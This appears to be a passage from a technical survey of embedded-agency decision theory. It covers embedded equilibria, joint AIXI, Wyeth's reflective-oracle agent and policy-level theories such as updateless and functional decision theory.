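Such errors matter less in these games when beliefs are decoupled. Kalai and Lehrer proved that any subjective equilibrium between decoupled agents produces the same play as some Nash equilibrium. Meulemans and colleagues call the counterpart of a Nash equilibrium for coupled beliefs an embedded equilibrium, in which all players share one account of how a change in one player's move relates to the others' moves. They prove that Kalai and Lehrer's result does not extend to coupled beliefs, because some subjective embedded equilibria produce play that no embedded equilibrium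 produces. If all the agents use the same mixture, however, their play approaches that of an approximate embedded equilibrium.

The guarantee is weaker still when agents are also uncertain about their rewards. Meulemans and colleagues show that, for any environment and any deterministic policies, some beliefs make those policies a subjective embedded equilibrium. Each agent need only believe that any departure from its policy would be disastrous, as under a dogmatic prior. In this setting, being an equilibrium under some beliefs is therefore no evidence that deterministic behaviour is sensible. To exclude bad behaviour, the agents' priors have to rule out the beliefs that support it.

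### Joint AIXI and Wyeth's proposal

The most direct way to build an evidential agent is to apply Solomonoff's mixture to the combined sequence of actions and percepts. Wyeth and Hutter call the result joint AIXI. It plans with the evidential rule, and its hypotheses are ordinary programs without an oracle. The agent is not one of these programs, so its actions may follow no pattern that the mixture can represent.

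They show that this can prevent joint AIXI from learning a trivial environment that returns each action, 0 or 1, as the reward. This is the earlier rule of repeated bits, with the odd-numbered bits as actions. For some sequences of actions, the total probability it gives to the correct rewards tends to 0.

The proof allows an adversary to choose the actions, and the action sequence must be incomputable. No one knows whether joint AIXI would ever choose such a sequence. It gets the most reward in this environment by always choosing 1, and that sequence is easy to learn, so the example gives little evidence of how the agent would behave.

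Wyeth and Hutter also show that, with normalised probabilities, the forecasts converge in every deterministic environment that lets the interaction continue forever, whatever actions the agent takes. Their proof relies on the earlier result about normalised forecasts, which Bauwens and Kuznetsov proved only in a slightly narrower form. It is not known whether the forecasts also converge in environments that involve chance.

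*Unbounded Embedded Agency* (Wyeth, 2025) proposes an agent that applies the evidential rule to a universal mixture over programs with access to a reflective oracle. The agent takes the action with the highest expected total reward, given the history and that action, and it predicts its later actions instead of planning them. With the oracle, the agent is itself a program in the mixture's class, so its forecasts along its own path converge to the truth.

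The agent benefits from predicting its own later actions when it does not fully control them. Wyeth gives the example of a robot that cleans up a nuclear disaster site, where radiation in some rooms flips bits in its memory and makes it misbehave. AIXI assumes that it will carry out whatever it plans, so it would keep going back into those rooms, expecting to behave properly each time. Wyeth's agent can learn from its record that it misbehaves there.

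The same feature can make the agent too cautious. In another of Wyeth's examples, an agent wants to reach a nearby island and is an excellent swimmer, but it could let itself sink after jumping in. If reaching the island is worth 1, staying put 0.5 and drowning 0, the agent jumps only if it gives itself more than an even chance of swimming. An agent that doubts it would swim stays on the shore and never learns that it would have. This is the same kind of failure as Self-AIXI's in the game with the "up" and "down" buttons.

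Wyeth tried to prove that an agent with enough trust in itself acts almost optimally, but has since marked the theorem as broken because the agent may undervalue actions it does not take. Another open question is what happens when learning drives the probability of an action very close to 0, for instance after the agent reads its own source code. Judging by the five-and-ten table, the result could be bad.

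Wyeth also finds that, with a reflective oracle, coupling makes little difference to the probabilities of whole histories. The joint mixture and the product of two separate mixtures, one over policies and one over environments, dominate each other, so an agent that starts with either can approximately learn the assumptions built into the other. But the constant factor between them can change the choice in a single untested case. In the twin game, raising the probability of a match from 0.5 to 0.8, a factor of only 1.6, reverses the choice.

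### Choosing a whole policy

The evidential rule updates on one action at a time. It forecasts the next percept without accounting for the actions the agent intends to take later, which Wyeth and Hutter consider somewhat short-sighted.

Suppose a benefactor has a copy of the agent's code. On Monday the benefactor uses the code to predict whether the agent will hand back $1 on Tuesday, and pays the agent $10 if the prediction is yes. These predictions are right 99% of the time. By Tuesday the agent already has any money it will get, so both the evidential and the causal rule recommend keeping the dollar. The benefactor nearly always foresees this, so the agent's expected gain is only 10 cents. An agent that committed before Monday to returning the dollar would expect to gain $8.91.

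Several theories evaluate policies instead of single actions. Everitt, Leike and Hutter defined a version of the evidential rule that updates on the agent's whole future policy. An agent that reconsidered on Tuesday would still keep the dollar, so it also needs a reason to stick to its earlier choice. In Wei Dai's updateless decision theory, the agent has such a reason because it judges policies by its prior, before any observations. In functional decision theory, which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares developed, the agent considers what would happen if its decision procedure gave a different output everywhere it runs. The other player in the twin game runs the same procedure, so the agent cooperates.

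Meulemans and colleagues leave out the policy-evidential and functional theories because these are hard to formalise for sequences of choices. One difficulty is updating on a policy. The mixture gives an action a probability directly because the action is part of the record, but a policy also covers histories that never occur. To update on a policy, the agent would need to find every universe in which it responds to all possible histories exactly as the policy specifies, and no general procedure can determine which programs those are.
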